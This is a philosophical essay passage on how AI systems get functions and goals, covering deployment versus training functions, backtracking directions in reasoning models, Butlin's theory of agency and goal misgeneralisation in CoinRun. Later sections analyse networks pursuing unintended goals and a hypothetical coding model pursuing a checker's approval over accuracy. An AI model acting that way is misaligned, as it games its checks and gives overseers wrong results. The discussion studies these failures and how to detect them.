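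Hurshman argued in 2024 that the components of opaque networks can't get functions from anyone's intentions. Engineers who write an ordinary program know what each routine is supposed to do, but nobody who trains a language model has any beliefs about what a particular pattern of activation does, so nothing seems to give the pattern a function. Houkes and Vermaas's theory would support him, since it holds that people can ascribe a function to a thing only if they believe it has the relevant capacity.

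The conference paper answers with the example of Roman concrete, which lasts unusually well in seawater because some of its minerals form tiny plate-like structures that resist fracture. The Romans couldn't have conceived of these structures, but they intended the concrete to withstand the sea. According to the paper, the minerals' function was to form the structures, because that is how they contributed to the intended result. In the same way, an intention about a whole AI system can give functions to components that nobody understands.

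This is a convincing reply to Hurshman, but it doesn't favour the deployment account over a historical one. The Romans presumably kept using the recipe because harbours built with it stood up, so a theory based on copying gives the minerals the same function. The two theories disagree only about the first successful batch. On the deployment account, its minerals had their function as soon as the builders poured it into the sea, whereas on a theory like Preston's, which has no derived functions, they had none until somebody repeated the recipe.

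The paper requires functions to set a standard and make misrepresentation possible, and it argues that deployment functions do both. But its definition for components, taken literally, has the same problem that Cummins's has with a cracked float. A component that fails to carry information about drug names contributes nothing by carrying it, so it doesn't seem to have the function it is failing to perform. The obvious remedy is to look at what the component does across many inputs. If a pattern of activation tracks drug names in most medical notes and thereby helps the system, it has the function of tracking them, and it misrepresents a note when it misses a drug name there. A component that has never worked would still have no function to fail at, unless we compared it with components in working copies of the same model.

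According to the paper, deployment functions have one clear advantage over etiological ones, because researchers who study the inner workings of models mostly want to predict failures and fix them. They care about what people now use a model for, not how it came to be. The paper is right about their aims, but a model's history often explains its failures. Coelho Mollo and Millière cite work by McCoy and colleagues, who start from the fact that language models learned to predict text and show how strongly the statistics of that text affect what the models do. A chatbot's misreading of a rare disease counts as a failure because of how people use the chatbot. But someone who wants to know why it happened should probably ask how often the disease appeared in the training data.

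### Whether deployment functions change too easily

The definition says "design, deploy, or use", which makes it very broad. Suppose a hospital deploys a system to code medical records, and a clerk uses it to write a limerick. By the definition, the system then has the deployment function of writing limericks. The same problem arose with the cook's fork, but a fork usually has one user at a time, whereas thousands of people may be using the same model at once for thousands of purposes.

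Having many functions isn't necessarily a problem, since on Houkes and Vermaas's theory an aspirin tablet has two. But the conference paper uses functions to determine what inner states represent, which makes having many of them harder to accept. Suppose some pattern of activation occurs whenever a text mentions chest pain. A hospital uses the model to code records, and the pattern helps because it carries information about the patient's symptoms. An insurer uses an identical model to detect fraud, and the pattern helps because false claims happen to mention chest pain unusually often, so it carries information about fraud. The same pattern, in response to the same words, would then represent a symptom at the hospital and fraud at the insurer, and it would begin to represent fraud when the insurer started using the model.

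Dennett accepted a change of this kind for the two-bitser in Panama, and a supporter of deployment functions could do the same for the insurer's model. But a researcher who suppressed the pattern would see the same changes in the model's outputs in both offices. The researcher could better predict those changes by saying that the pattern represents chest pain in both offices and that the insurer treats chest pain as a sign of fraud. This description depends on how the model works, not on who deployed it.

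Restricting which uses count would help with the limerick. For example, the definition could count a use only if someone responsible for the system has adopted it and told others, much as Houkes and Vermaas require people to communicate a use plan. But the insurer would meet this condition, so the pattern's meaning could still change.

If we ignore deployment, we also overlook some failures. In a robot system called SayCan, a language model breaks spoken instructions into simple steps, and a separate controller carries them out. Nobody trained the language model further on whether the robot succeeded. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that connecting it to a robot did not change what its states are about. That is plausible as a claim about representation, but if someone asks for a sponge and the model plans a route that ends in a cupboard, it has failed at the job it was put there to do,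 whatever its training rewarded.

It may therefore be best to say that deployment determines what the whole system is for, and that training determines what its inner states represent. Coelho Mollo and Millière come close to this division in their blog post. They observe that many AI systems now combine language models with memory, search and other tools, and suggest that different components may acquire content through different histories, functions and roles. The conference paper would reject the division, because on its view purposes should determine content as well.

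### A model that codes medical records

To code a hospital's medical records, someone reads the doctor's notes and assigns a standard code to each diagnosis and treatment, mainly for billing and statistics. Suppose a company pre-trains a language model on text, fine-tunes it as a general assistant and sells access to it. A hospital then writes instructions for coding records and uses the model to code them, without changing its weights.

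| Source of function | After pre-training | After fine-tuning | In the hospital |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The maker's intention | Being a basis for products | Helping users | Helping users, with coding as one example at most |
| A use plan | Being a basis for products, if the company has good reason to expect this to work | Helping users in the ways the company describes | Coding records, once staff have instructions and good reason to trust them |
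| Training as selection | Predicting text, and perhaps tracking what it is about | Also giving helpful and accurate answers | No change |
| A history of copying alone | Whatever explains why people keep making such models | Helping users, once companies make assistants because earlier ones helped | Coding records, once people make or keep such models because they code well |
| Role in a system (Cummins) | Supplying predictions, relative to an analysis of the company's product | Supplying answers, relative to an analysis of the chat service | Supplying codes, relative to an analysis of the hospital's billing |
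| Deployment | Being a basis for products | Helping users | Coding records, from the first day |

The theories often imply the same verdict about a mistake even where they imply different functions. If a note says that the patient's mother had diabetes and the model gives the patient the code for diabetes, the model has answered inaccurately as an assistant and also coded the note wrongly. Only Cummins's theory doesn't count this as a mistake, because it sets no standard.

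In other cases, whether an output is a mistake depends on whether training or deployment gives the system its function. Suppose many hospitals exaggerate the severity of pneumonia because insurers pay more for severe cases, and the training text is full of their records. A hospital then uses the model to code its cases, and the model assigns a mild case the code for a severe one. The model has correctly predicted what a hospital would write. Fine-tuning rewarded accuracy, but perhaps none of the raters ever saw a medical record, so it didn't affect this habit. A theorist who relies on training alone might have to say that the part of the network that produces the exaggerated code is doing what it is for. The hospital will say that its coding system is making mistakes, and the hospital seems right.

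If the hospital then fine-tunes the model on records that its own staff have checked, accurate coding also becomes the model's function by the standard of training. The standards of training and deployment give different results mainly when people have begun using a model for a task but no one has yet trained it for that task. The car socket was in a similar position when drivers used it to charge phones but carmakers had not yet begun to fit it for that purpose.

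Article 3 of the AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI systems, defines a system's *intended purpose* as the use that its *provider* intends, as stated in the provider's instructions, sales material and technical documents. The provider is roughly whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. This definition is closer to a communicated use plan than to Neander's private hope, and it doesn't depend on the training objective or a user's habits. The Act allows a user to give a system a new purpose, but if the change makes the system *high-risk*, Article 25 treats that user as the provider and transfers the provider's duties to it. Coding records for billing would probably not have this effect, but using the same assistant to decide which emergency patients to treat first normally would, because the Act lists emergency triage among its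 high-risk uses.

### Old parts in new roles

Fine-tuning modifies an existing network, so new abilities may depend on parts that formed for other reasons. In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) looked for an example in *reasoning models*, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. These models often *backtrack*, abandoning one line of thought for another, typically with a word like "Wait".

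The researchers compared a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, with Llama-3.1-8B, the *base model* that developers had fine-tuned to make it. They gave the reasoning model 300 prompts and used GPT-4o to find the sentences in which it backtracked. They then ran the same text through both models and recorded the activations at the tenth of 32 layers, a few words before each instance of backtracking. For each model, they averaged these activations and subtracted the average for sentences in general. The result is a *direction*, a list of numbers that they could add to a model's activations while it was writing.

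When Ward and colleagues added the base model's direction to the reasoning model, the reasoning model wrote "wait" and "hmm" much more often. The direction worked about as well as the one from the reasoning model itself, but neither made the base model backtrack. The two directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.74, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated ones. Several other changes to the activations, including random noise, had weaker effects. The base model's direction did not work simply by making the word "wait" more probable. Ward and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning repurposed something that the base model already represented.

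To count as an exaptation, the direction must be older than its current useful role. The experiment gives good evidence that the direction existed before backtracking. Nobody knows what it did in the base model, though Ward and colleagues suspect that it represents something more abstract. It can still count as an exaptation without a known earlier role, because Gould and Vrba's definition doesn't require one.

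It is less certain that the direction now has a useful role. Adding it produces more backtracking, but that doesn't show that the model normally relies on it. Ward and colleagues found that each can occur without the other, and they think the direction is only one of several triggers. They also measured how often the model wrote certain words, not whether its answers improved. Those words are an imperfect sign of backtracking, since the researchers judged about 83 per cent of the sentences picked out this way to be real cases. Other work they cite does attribute a substantial part of reasoning models' advantage in accuracy to backtracking. The direction is therefore probably an exaptation, though the evidence comes from a single model.

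If so, the direction resembles the black heron's wing. It is much the same in both models, and fine-tuning must have changed how the rest of the network responds to it. If training counts as selection, those changes are adaptations in Gould and Vrba's sense, like the changes behind the heron's posture.

The changes made by fine-tuning may be extensive. *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States* (2026) treats a model's activations during reasoning as a series of distinct states, and compares how base models and reasoning models move between them. Across four benchmarks and models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights, reasoning models had more differentiated patterns of movement. Transferring their dynamics to base models improved performance on difficult problems. The paper concludes that fine-tuning reorganises how a model reasons over time. Such reorganisation is compatible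 with the reuse of old parts, since evolution also reorganised the bodies of flying animals around feathers that they already had.

The direction's function in the reasoning model depends on the theory. Developers made this model by *distillation*, training it to imitate text from a larger reasoning model. If training confers functions, the direction is most directly for producing text like the larger model's, and is for reaching correct answers only insofar as that text contained them. On the deployment account, a student who uses the model for her algebra homework gives it the function of solving algebra problems. The direction then has the function of triggering backtracking if backtracking helps the model solve them.

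Whole models provide clearer cases of reuse. To build Flamingo, a system that answers questions about pictures, engineers took a finished language model, froze its weights and trained new parts to connect it to a network that processes images. The language model had learned to predict text before it was used to help describe pictures, so it clearly meets Gould and Vrba's definition of exaptation. They would have called describing pictures an effect of the language model, and a theorist who relies on training would agree, because pictures played no part in shaping the frozen weights. The engineers who chose the model for the job would more naturally say that describing pictures is what it is for in this system.

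## When having a function amounts to having a goal

A model may have the function of coding a hospital's medical records without having that as its goal. A heart, similarly, has a function but no goal. It goes on beating against a blocked artery, whereas a cook whose fork bends picks up a spoon. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, calls both pumping and cooking norm-governed, meaning that some non-arbitrary standard applies to them, so they can be done well or badly. No such standard applies to a glacier, which can't succeed or fail. Butlin uses "agents" to mean things that pursue goals, and he asks what they have that hearts lack. He explains both functions and goals by history, whereas Boorse explained functions by goals.

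### Pecking at red pellets

Butlin begins with the philosopher Fred Dretske, who held that an action is behaviour governed by thought. On Dretske's theory, an output of type B is an action if an internal state of type R causes it and three conditions hold:

- R-states are correlated with some feature E of the environment.
- The system learns to produce B when it is in an R-state.
- It learns this partly because R-states are correlated with E.

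Suppose a bird pecks at various things and finds that red pellets taste good. Its visual system enters a certain state when red pellets are in view, and the bird learns to peck when that state occurs. It would not have learned this if the state had nothing to do with red pellets. Dretske concluded that the state now represents red pellets and that the bird pecks because of what the state represents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* explains that he thought a state represents whatever it has the function of indicating, so the bird can be wrong, for instance when it pecks at a red bead.

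Dennett objected that evolution or a designer could set up the same connection, so it is unclear why learning should matter. One reason to require learning is that thermostats would otherwise count as agents, as would the scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer. Butlin admits that the requirement needs more defence than this, but he accepts it and argues that the theory is too generous even with it.

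His counterexample is AlexNet, a program from 2012 that sorts images into 1,000 categories. Once AlexNet has been trained on labelled images, pictures of pandas produce a characteristic pattern inside the network, and the pattern causes the output "panda". AlexNet learned this response because the pattern was correlated with pandas. It therefore meets all three conditions, although sorting images seems to be only its function, not its goal.

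A defender of Dretske could accept that AlexNet performs very simple actions, but then spam filters would be agents too, and "agent" would no longer distinguish things that pursue something from things that merely perform a function. Butlin also excludes AlexNet for a more specific reason. The network's answer to one picture doesn't affect which picture comes next, so it can't learn to give an answer for the sake of what will follow.

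### Credit for later success

In reinforcement learning, by contrast, an output usually affects the next input. The system also receives a reward rather than the correct answer. The reward is a number that may be positive, negative or zero. To do well over a whole game, the system may have to choose a move that earns nothing now but makes a large reward possible later.

Butlin's main example is DQN, a system that learned to play Atari video games from the pixels on the screen and the score. It uses a method called Q-learning, which estimates the total reward to expect after taking action *a* in situation *s*. This estimate is written Q(*s*, *a*). After each action, the method calculates the *temporal-difference error*:

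R + γ Q(*s*′, *a*′) − Q(*s*, *a*)

R is the reward just received, *s*′ is the new situation, and *a*′ is the action with the highest estimate in *s*′. The discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less. The error is therefore the difference between the old estimate and a new one based on more information, and the method moves the old estimate part of the way towards the new one.

Suppose a player in a hall can take a gem worth 1 point, which ends the round, or open a door, which earns nothing. Behind the door is a lever worth 10 points, and pulling it also ends the round. Let γ be 0.9, and let each update change the estimate by half the error. The estimates for the door and the lever start at 0, while the estimate for the gem has already been learned and is 1. The player opens the door and pulls the lever in each of three rounds, at first because it is still exploring.

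| Round | Error for opening the door | New estimate for the door | Error for pulling the lever | New estimate for the lever |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 | 10 + 0 − 0 = 10 | 5 |
| 2 | 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5 | 2.25 | 10 + 0 − 5 = 5 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 0 + 0.9 × 7.5 − 2.25 = 4.5 | 4.5 | 10 + 0 − 7.5 = 2.5 | 8.75 |

Opening the door has never earned a point, but after the second round the system rates it above the gem because it now gives the door credit for making the lever available. With more rounds, the estimates approach 9 for the door and 10 for the lever. A system that compared only immediate rewards would keep taking the gem.

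Butlin proposes that something is an agent if and only if it meets two conditions. It must produce some of its outputs selectively in response to inputs, as a result of a process that includes learning. That process must also be sensitive to instrumental value, meaning it uses information about how outputs affect later inputs and works to increase some kind of feedback over a whole episode. We can then explain why a game-playing system opens a door by saying that doing so has tended to bring more reward later. This explanation attributes a goal to the whole system, because only the whole system plays the game, while its parts have functions, as a heart does.

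Methods that build a model of the environment and look several steps ahead also qualify, as do methods that play many complete games and average the results. Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, adds that systems that look ahead with a learned model can reasonably be said to act for reasons. A program that plans with a model its programmers supplied does not qualify, because it hasn't learned. A program that learns which of several slot machines pays best generally doesn't qualify either, because pulling one arm doesn't change the situation it faces next.

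Butlin accepts that, on this view, two systems with the same behaviour can differ in whether they have goals. Someone could record what DQN does in every situation and use supervised learning to train a second network to copy it. The copy would open the door too, but its training would have favoured this only because DQN did it. Butlin concludes that the copy isn't an agent. He says the same about a newly formed Swampman. His position is consistent, but it will not persuade anyone who thinks Swampman's heart is for pumping.

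### A model that learned from text and then from rewards

While a language model is learning to predict text, its predictions have no effect on the text it receives next. Butlin therefore denies that a model with only this training is an agent. When people use the model to write a page, each word it produces becomes part of its next input, but its training never favoured a word for what that word would make possible later.

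Some translation programs compare several complete sentences before they choose one. Butlin thinks this is not enough to make them agents, because they choose a sentence for its probability and not for its effect on later inputs. He describes a chatbot that could be an agent. It would predict how a person would respond to each possible reply, evaluate the conversations that might follow, and choose its reply accordingly.

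Reinforcement learning makes it harder to judge whether a system has a goal. To make InstructGPT, developers took a text-predicting model and trained it further, rewarding replies that people judged to be good. Whether this gave the model a goal by Butlin's standard depends on what we count as one output. If the output is a whole reply and the reward depends only on that reply, the training resembles the slot-machine example. If each word is an output, early words change the inputs for later ones, and the final reward reinforces early words that led to a good reply. The model then seems to meet both conditions.

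Counting words, or at least steps, seems right for a reasoning model, whose early steps are useful mainly because they help it reach a correct answer later. For models trained on long tasks with tools, it hardly matters how we count, because the result of any search or code the model runs becomes part of its next input. By Butlin's standard, rewarding such a model for finishing the whole task would give it a goal.

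Ward, Lin and colleagues studied backtracking in a distilled reasoning model, which had learned to imitate a larger model that developers had trained with rewards. If imitation was the smaller model's only training in reasoning, Butlin's account implies that the larger model may pursue correct answers while the smaller one does not, even when both write the same solution.

### Goals without a history

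Dennett's *intentional stance* applies regardless of this difference. Someone who takes this stance towards a thing treats it as rational, works out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predicts that it will act accordingly. According to *Can AI systems have free will?* (List, 2025), Dennett counts anything as an intentional system if this method yields many useful predictions about it. A network that copies DQN is as predictable in this way as DQN itself, so by this test either both are intentional systems or neither is.

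List worries that this definition makes agency depend on the observer. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) reads Dennett this way, as denying any observer-independent truth about whether a system is a goal-directed agent. List asks instead whether we have good explanatory reasons to view the system as an agent. MacDermott and Everitt's *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) is one attempt to make the idea precise. It models how something would behave if it were pursuing a given goal, and uses the model to measure how goal-directed its actual behaviour is.

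*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes a different test, by which agents are systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions influenced the world differently. A rock of the right size may block a pipe as well as a plug does, but it would not change if the pipe were wider, so it fails this test.

Their simplest example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. Cheese lies to the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise to the left. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes where it means to with probability 0.75 and otherwise slides the opposite way. If it heads right, it gets the cheese with probability

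0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70.

If it heads left, the probability is 0.30. Now suppose the ice gets worse, so that the mouse goes where it means to with probability only 0.25. The mouse now does better by heading left in order to slide right. A mouse that learned about the ice and changed direction would be an agent, but a clockwork mouse that always headed right would not, even though it would have done equally well on the original ice.

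This test doesn't require a thing to have ancestors, but its origin still matters in another way. If an engineer rewired a heater so that it cooled the room, the existing thermostat would keep switching it on when the room was cold, so the thermostat alone is not an agent. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat and the process that created it, taken together, as an agent. They treat trained systems the same way. Engineers often freeze a network's weights after training, and the frozen network generally won't adapt if the effects of its actions change. In that case, the network is not an agent, though the training process is.

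Butlin disagrees about frozen networks. He calls them agents because their outputs still result from learning of the right kind. His view fits how we explain a single move, since the frozen DQN still opens the door because of what opening doors led to during training. The adaptation test is more useful for predicting what the network will do if the game changes.

### The coin and the right-hand end

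In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained a network to play CoinRun, a game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Touching the coin brings a reward of 10, and nothing else is rewarded. In all 100,000 training levels, the coin was at the far right beside a wall. The researchers then tested the network on modified levels, where the coin was in a random place that the character could reach.

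The network still got past the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and went on to the right-hand end. Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralisation*, in which a system keeps its abilities in new surroundings but appears to pursue something other than what its training rewarded. In an ordinary failure, the network would have run into an enemy or got stuck.

Counting coins is a poor way to detect this failure. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun*, and their network got the coin in 59.13 per cent of 50,000 test levels. A simple program that only moved or jumped to the right got it in 55.50 per cent, because the coin was often in the way. The difference may only mean that the network was better at avoiding monsters and lava. In one level, the network jumped against the right-hand wall indefinitely with the coin behind it in plain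 view.

Langosco and colleagues also tested whether the network was heading for the wall or simply moving right. They replaced the end wall with one that the character could pass through. The character reached this wall 114 times, and each time it passed through and kept going right. The network also has a *critic*, which estimates how much reward to expect and helps train the part that chooses the moves. The critic's estimates were highest just before the wall. Across 950 images, the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to them.

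The proposed ways of identifying a goal therefore give different answers.

| What determines the goal | Answer for the trained network |
| --- | --- |
| The designers' intention | Getting the coin |
| The history of training | Getting the coin, since only the coin brought a reward |
| The present behaviour of the part that chooses moves | Moving right |
| The critic's estimates | Being at the end wall |
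| Adaptation, with the weights frozen | No goal |
| Adaptation, with the training process included | Getting the coin |

The row for intention needs a qualification. The researchers placed the coins to show that a network could learn the wrong thing, so in one sense they intended it to miss the coin. But they stipulate that the coin is the "intended objective", as it would be for an engineer who wanted a network that collects coins.

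Every successful run in training reached both the coin and the right-hand end, but moving right persisted because it led to the coin. It would not have persisted if touching the coin had brought no reward. In the same way, selection favoured hearts because they pumped, although every heart that pumped also thumped. If training counts as selection, then the network is for collecting coins.

It doesn't follow that collecting coins is the network's goal. A goal is supposed to explain the adjustments a system makes, and the network's jumps and detours take it further right, not closer to a coin it has already passed. It seems best to say that the network has the function of collecting coins and the goal of moving right. Butlin would probably object, because on his account actions aim at the reward that shaped them. He could say that the network is pursuing the coin by a method that no longer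 works. That describes the first test level well enough, but it is harder to accept after thousands of levels in which the network leaves visible coins behind.

Small changes in training make the goal match the function again. Langosco and colleagues found that the network went after the coin much more reliably when just 2 per cent of the training levels had randomly placed coins. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a paper from another group, similarly reports that a network trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level could find them anywhere in new levels.

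Armstrong and colleagues tried to correct the goal without giving any rewards in the new levels. Their company's algorithm compared the old levels with the new and produced two guesses about what the reward had been for. A person could look at a picture of each and choose the coin. After more training on that guess, the network got the coin in 71.70 per cent of levels. A version without human help that pursued both guesses got it in 65.42 per cent. These results come from a company testing its own product on a single game. The better result used extra information that came from a person's intention, because someone had to say which of the two goals, both consistent with the old levels, was right.

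### Flies and small dark things

Philosophers discuss the same difficulty using the example of a frog that snaps at lead pellets. The signal that makes it snap might mean "fly", "food" or "small dark moving thing". Where frogs evolved, all three descriptions usually fit the same objects, much as the coin and the right-hand end were in the same place in the training levels. A lead pellet fits only the third description, so it separates the three, as moving the coin separated it from the right-hand end.

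*Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* calls this the *indeterminacy problem*. A theory has this problem if it allows several contents for a state when science and common sense recognise only one. Biologists may disagree about whether certain neurons represent prey, a flying insect, a small target or a black dot, but they are reluctant to say the neurons represent all of these.

A theorist can often narrow the choice by asking which property produced the benefit. Flies fed the frog's ancestors because they were nutritious, not because they were dark, just as the coin brought the reward, not the right-hand end. This favours "food" over "small dark thing". A theorist who asks what the frog's eye can distinguish will instead prefer "small dark thing", because the eye reacts to a pellet as it does to a fly. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether a signal's meaning depends on what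 it achieved or on what triggers it.

In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained a network to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it mazes containing a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went to the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials, which excluded mazes where it had to pass through the red line to reach the gem. Every object that had brought a reward in training was both yellow and a line, and neither property contributed more than the other to the reward. The history of training therefore leaves open whether the network was for finding yellow things or lines, although its behaviour clearly favours yellow.

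In such a case, Dennett would say that neither reading is the true one. Bergman (2024) also thinks that theories based on function can accept some indeterminacy, but argues that their defenders must then work out how much and of what kind. The indeterminacy matters little for the frog, since we already know what it will snap at. With a trained network, people usually want to know what it will do in untested surroundings, so a history that fits two goals equally well is a reason for caution.

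*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) states this warning in general terms. It calls a training environment *ambiguous* between two goals if nothing in the training situations distinguishes them. The result is only that training in such an environment may produce a system that pursues the wrong goal elsewhere while keeping its abilities. Which goal a network learns also depends on which is easier to learn, and in CoinRun moving right was apparently easier to learn than looking for coins.

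### Do language models have goals?

No experiment on a language model has yet been as clear as the experiment that moved the coin. One obstacle is that people usually tell a model what to do. If a prompt gives a model an objective and the model then deceives someone to achieve it, its training and the prompt may fully explain the deception. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) calls this an identification problem, because the same behaviour is consistent with an objective that comes entirely from outside the system. The paper reserves "agency" for behaviour driven by an objective that belongs to the system itself. According to the paper, no known experiment on deception establishes this.

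That standard is stricter than the one in this section. A person who accepts an errand has the goal of completing it, and a model that adapts its behaviour to carry out an instruction might have a goal in the same sense. Whether such a goal could ever be the model's own is a separate question. But the paper identifies a real weakness in the evidence. If the objective disappears when the prompt does, the experiment has shown that the model can work towards a goal someone gives it, but not that training gave it one.

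Several philosophical theories require little for a system to have goals. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) considers language agents, programs that use a language model to plan and choose actions, and that store their beliefs and desires as ordinary sentences. It concludes that such programs have both beliefs and desires on many accounts of what these are. For example, one theory holds that thinking uses an inner language, which for these programs would be English. One exception is the view that beliefs and desires require internal workings like those of human psychology, because these programs are built very differently.

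The sceptics often have a more demanding notion in mind. Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that language models are not agents in the sense that moral responsibility requires, because their outputs are neither commitments nor guided by reasons. On this view, randomly sampling from probable words doesn't amount to making a choice. One could accept this and still think that a model has goals in Butlin's minimal sense. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the broader claim that there is no strong evidence that AI systems have the forms of agency people attribute to them. It adds that even if a model's words are about the world because of their function, this wouldn't show that the model uses them intentionally.

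In *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood*, Francis Rhys Ward (2025) finds mixed evidence that language models are agents. He counts a system as an agent to the extent that it adapts its behaviour robustly, in many environments, to achieve coherent goals. Language models work in many environments, but they may change their behaviour for seemingly arbitrary reasons, such as an irrelevant feature of the prompt. Reinforcement learning arguably makes them more coherent, and tools let them pursue goals over longer periods. Ward regards his definition as essentially equivalent to saying that it is useful to describe the system in terms of beliefs and goals. The frozen CoinRun network suggests that the two are not equivalent. It is useful to say that the network is trying to go right, but if somebody swapped its controls, it would presumably not adapt, and would keep pressing the old button and run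 into the left-hand wall.

In *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, Chiappetta and Mahari (2026) propose that evaluators score a system's behaviour directly, giving it 0 to 4 points each for purpose, foresight, volition, commitment over time and coherence, and then average the scores. In their example, an imaginary assistant that drafts contracts scores about 3.0, high enough to call for extra supervision. They say that nobody has validated the scale and that systems might score differently under evaluation than in real use. The average also measures how strongly a system seems to pursue something, but doesn't identify what it pursues. The CoinRun network would get the same score for commitment whether it was pursuing the coin or the right-hand end of the level.

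### Evidence that would separate the answers

Suppose developers train a model to code medical records and reward it whenever an automatic checker accepts its codes. If the checker is right about every record used in training, the model might come to pursue accurate codes or the checker's approval, and its behaviour in training would fit either goal.

Giving the model records that the checker is known to misjudge would be like moving the coin. If the model assigned the wrong codes that the checker accepts, that would be evidence that it was pursuing approval. The developers should also remove any instruction to satisfy the checker, since otherwise the behaviour might come from the prompt. They would need to test more than one record, because the model might have learned a habit that happens to suit the checker.

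To distinguish a habit from a goal, the developers could change what the model's actions achieve. For example, they could tell the model, without training it further, that the checker now rejects codes it used to accept. A model pursuing approval should then change its codes, while one with a fixed habit should keep using the old ones. Kenton and colleagues propose this test, but a language model can learn about a change by reading about it and a frozen game-player can't, so their conclusion about frozen networks may not extend to language models.

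The developers could also search the model's activations for a pattern that tracked whether the checker would accept a code. If they found one, they could alter it, as the researchers altered Othello-GPT's representation of the board. If the model then chose different codes to suit the altered prediction, that would be evidence that the prediction guided its choices. Finding the pattern alone would not show this, because a model can carry information about approval without using it to choose anything.

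None of these tests would settle the disagreement between Butlin and Dennett. If a second model had learned only by imitating the first and responded identically in every test, Butlin would say that only the first had a goal, while Dennett would see no difference. A hospital can predict what both models will do without deciding who is right, as long as neither is trained further. But if the hospital replaces the checker and each model's original training then resumes, the first will begin to adapt to what the new checker accepts, while the second will change only if the first does.

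## Whether an artifact can have purposes and interests of its own

A model that changes its codes to suit a new checker may well have the goal of winning the checker's approval. Many philosophers would still deny that this goal is the model's own, because developers chose what to reward, a hospital chose the task, and the model carries out what they want. On this view, an artifact's purposes always come from its makers or users. A clock keeps time for people who want to know it, and if nobody did, running fast or stopping wouldn't be bad for the clock. An oak, by contrast, grows and heals its bark even if nobody has any use for oaks. Its purposes seem to be *intrinsic*, meaning that they come from the tree itself.

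### Parts that make one another

Aristotle denied that a crafted thing has an inner source of change. Immanuel Kant gave a careful modern version of the contrast between organisms and artifacts in his *Critique of the Power of Judgment* (1790). Nahas (2025) explains in *Organisms as Agents* that, for Kant, both have an intricate order that people associate with design and that matter would be extremely unlikely to form by itself. But Kant held that organisms also grow, repair themselves and reproduce, which no artifact could do.

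Kant called organisms natural purposes, and held that each part of an organism is both a means and an end for the others. A tree's roots supply water to its leaves, its leaves make the sugar that feeds its roots, and neither would last long without the other. In a clock, one wheel turns the next, but it doesn't make the next wheel or replace it when it wears out.

This leaves the question of how such intricate order could arise, which many people think Darwin answered. It also leaves the question of how things with this order come to act for ends of their own. A history of selection can explain how the oak got its leaves, but it is less clear that it explains why making sugar now counts as a success for the oak.

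### A heart, a candle flame and a server

Mossio, Saborido and Moreno (2009), in *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions*, base both function and its standard on what a system now does to keep itself in existence. In a later paper, Saborido, Mossio and Moreno (2011), in *Biological Organization and Cross-Generation Functions*, summarise the idea as a trait's contribution to maintaining the organisation that in turn maintains the trait. The full definition has three conditions. A trait T has a function in a system S if and only if:

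1. T contributes to maintaining S's organisation.
2. T is produced and maintained under constraints that this organisation exerts.
3. S is *organisationally differentiated*, which means that it produces distinct parts that help to maintain it in different ways.

The first two conditions describe a loop, which Mossio and colleagues call *closure*. A heart meets them because it pumps the blood that carries nutrients to the cells and waste away from them, while the rest of the body grows the heart and keeps it alive. The third condition also holds, since the body produces lungs, kidneys and other parts that do different jobs. Pumping is therefore the heart's function.

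A candle flame has closure too. Its heat vaporises the wax, keeps the temperature high enough for burning and sets up a current of air that brings in oxygen. This sustains the burning that produces the flame. Mossio and colleagues think this already creates a standard, because the flame must do these things or go out. But the flame fails the third condition, so nothing in it has a function. However many chemicals take part, they all produce one overall pattern, and the flame doesn't build separate parts for separate jobs.

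Suppose a company runs a language model on a server with a cooling fan. The fan helps keep the server running, since the processors would overheat without it. The server powers the fan and controls its speed but can't replace it. The server didn't make any of its parts, including the fan, so it isn't differentiated in the required sense, although it contains more kinds of component than a flame does.

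| Part or process | Helps to maintain the system | The system produces and maintains it | The system produces parts with different jobs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Heart in an animal | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Burning in a candle flame | Yes | Yes | No |
| Oxygen in an animal | Yes | No | Yes |
| Fan in a server | Yes, while the server runs | No | No |

Mossio and colleagues call things like oxygen *useful*, because an animal depends on them but doesn't produce them. The server is different again, because as a piece of equipment it doesn't need to maintain itself. A flame that stops burning no longer exists, and an animal whose metabolism stops soon falls apart. But a server can stand in a cupboard for a year with the model's weights on its disk and work as before when someone switches it on.

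The result depends on where we draw the boundary of the system. The model answers customers' questions, the customers pay, and the company spends some of the money on electricity and new fans. If the system is the company and its suppliers, the fan helps to maintain an organisation that produces and maintains fans. Mossio and colleagues have some reason to allow this. They say a nose can have the secondary function of holding up glasses, as part of a more complex way of living that includes glasses. They also admit that reproductive organs don't maintain the individual that has them, and suggest that these organs function within a larger system, the chain of generations. If a chain of generations can maintain itself in the relevant sense, perhaps a company can too. But the fan would then serve the company, and the server would still have no purposes of its own.

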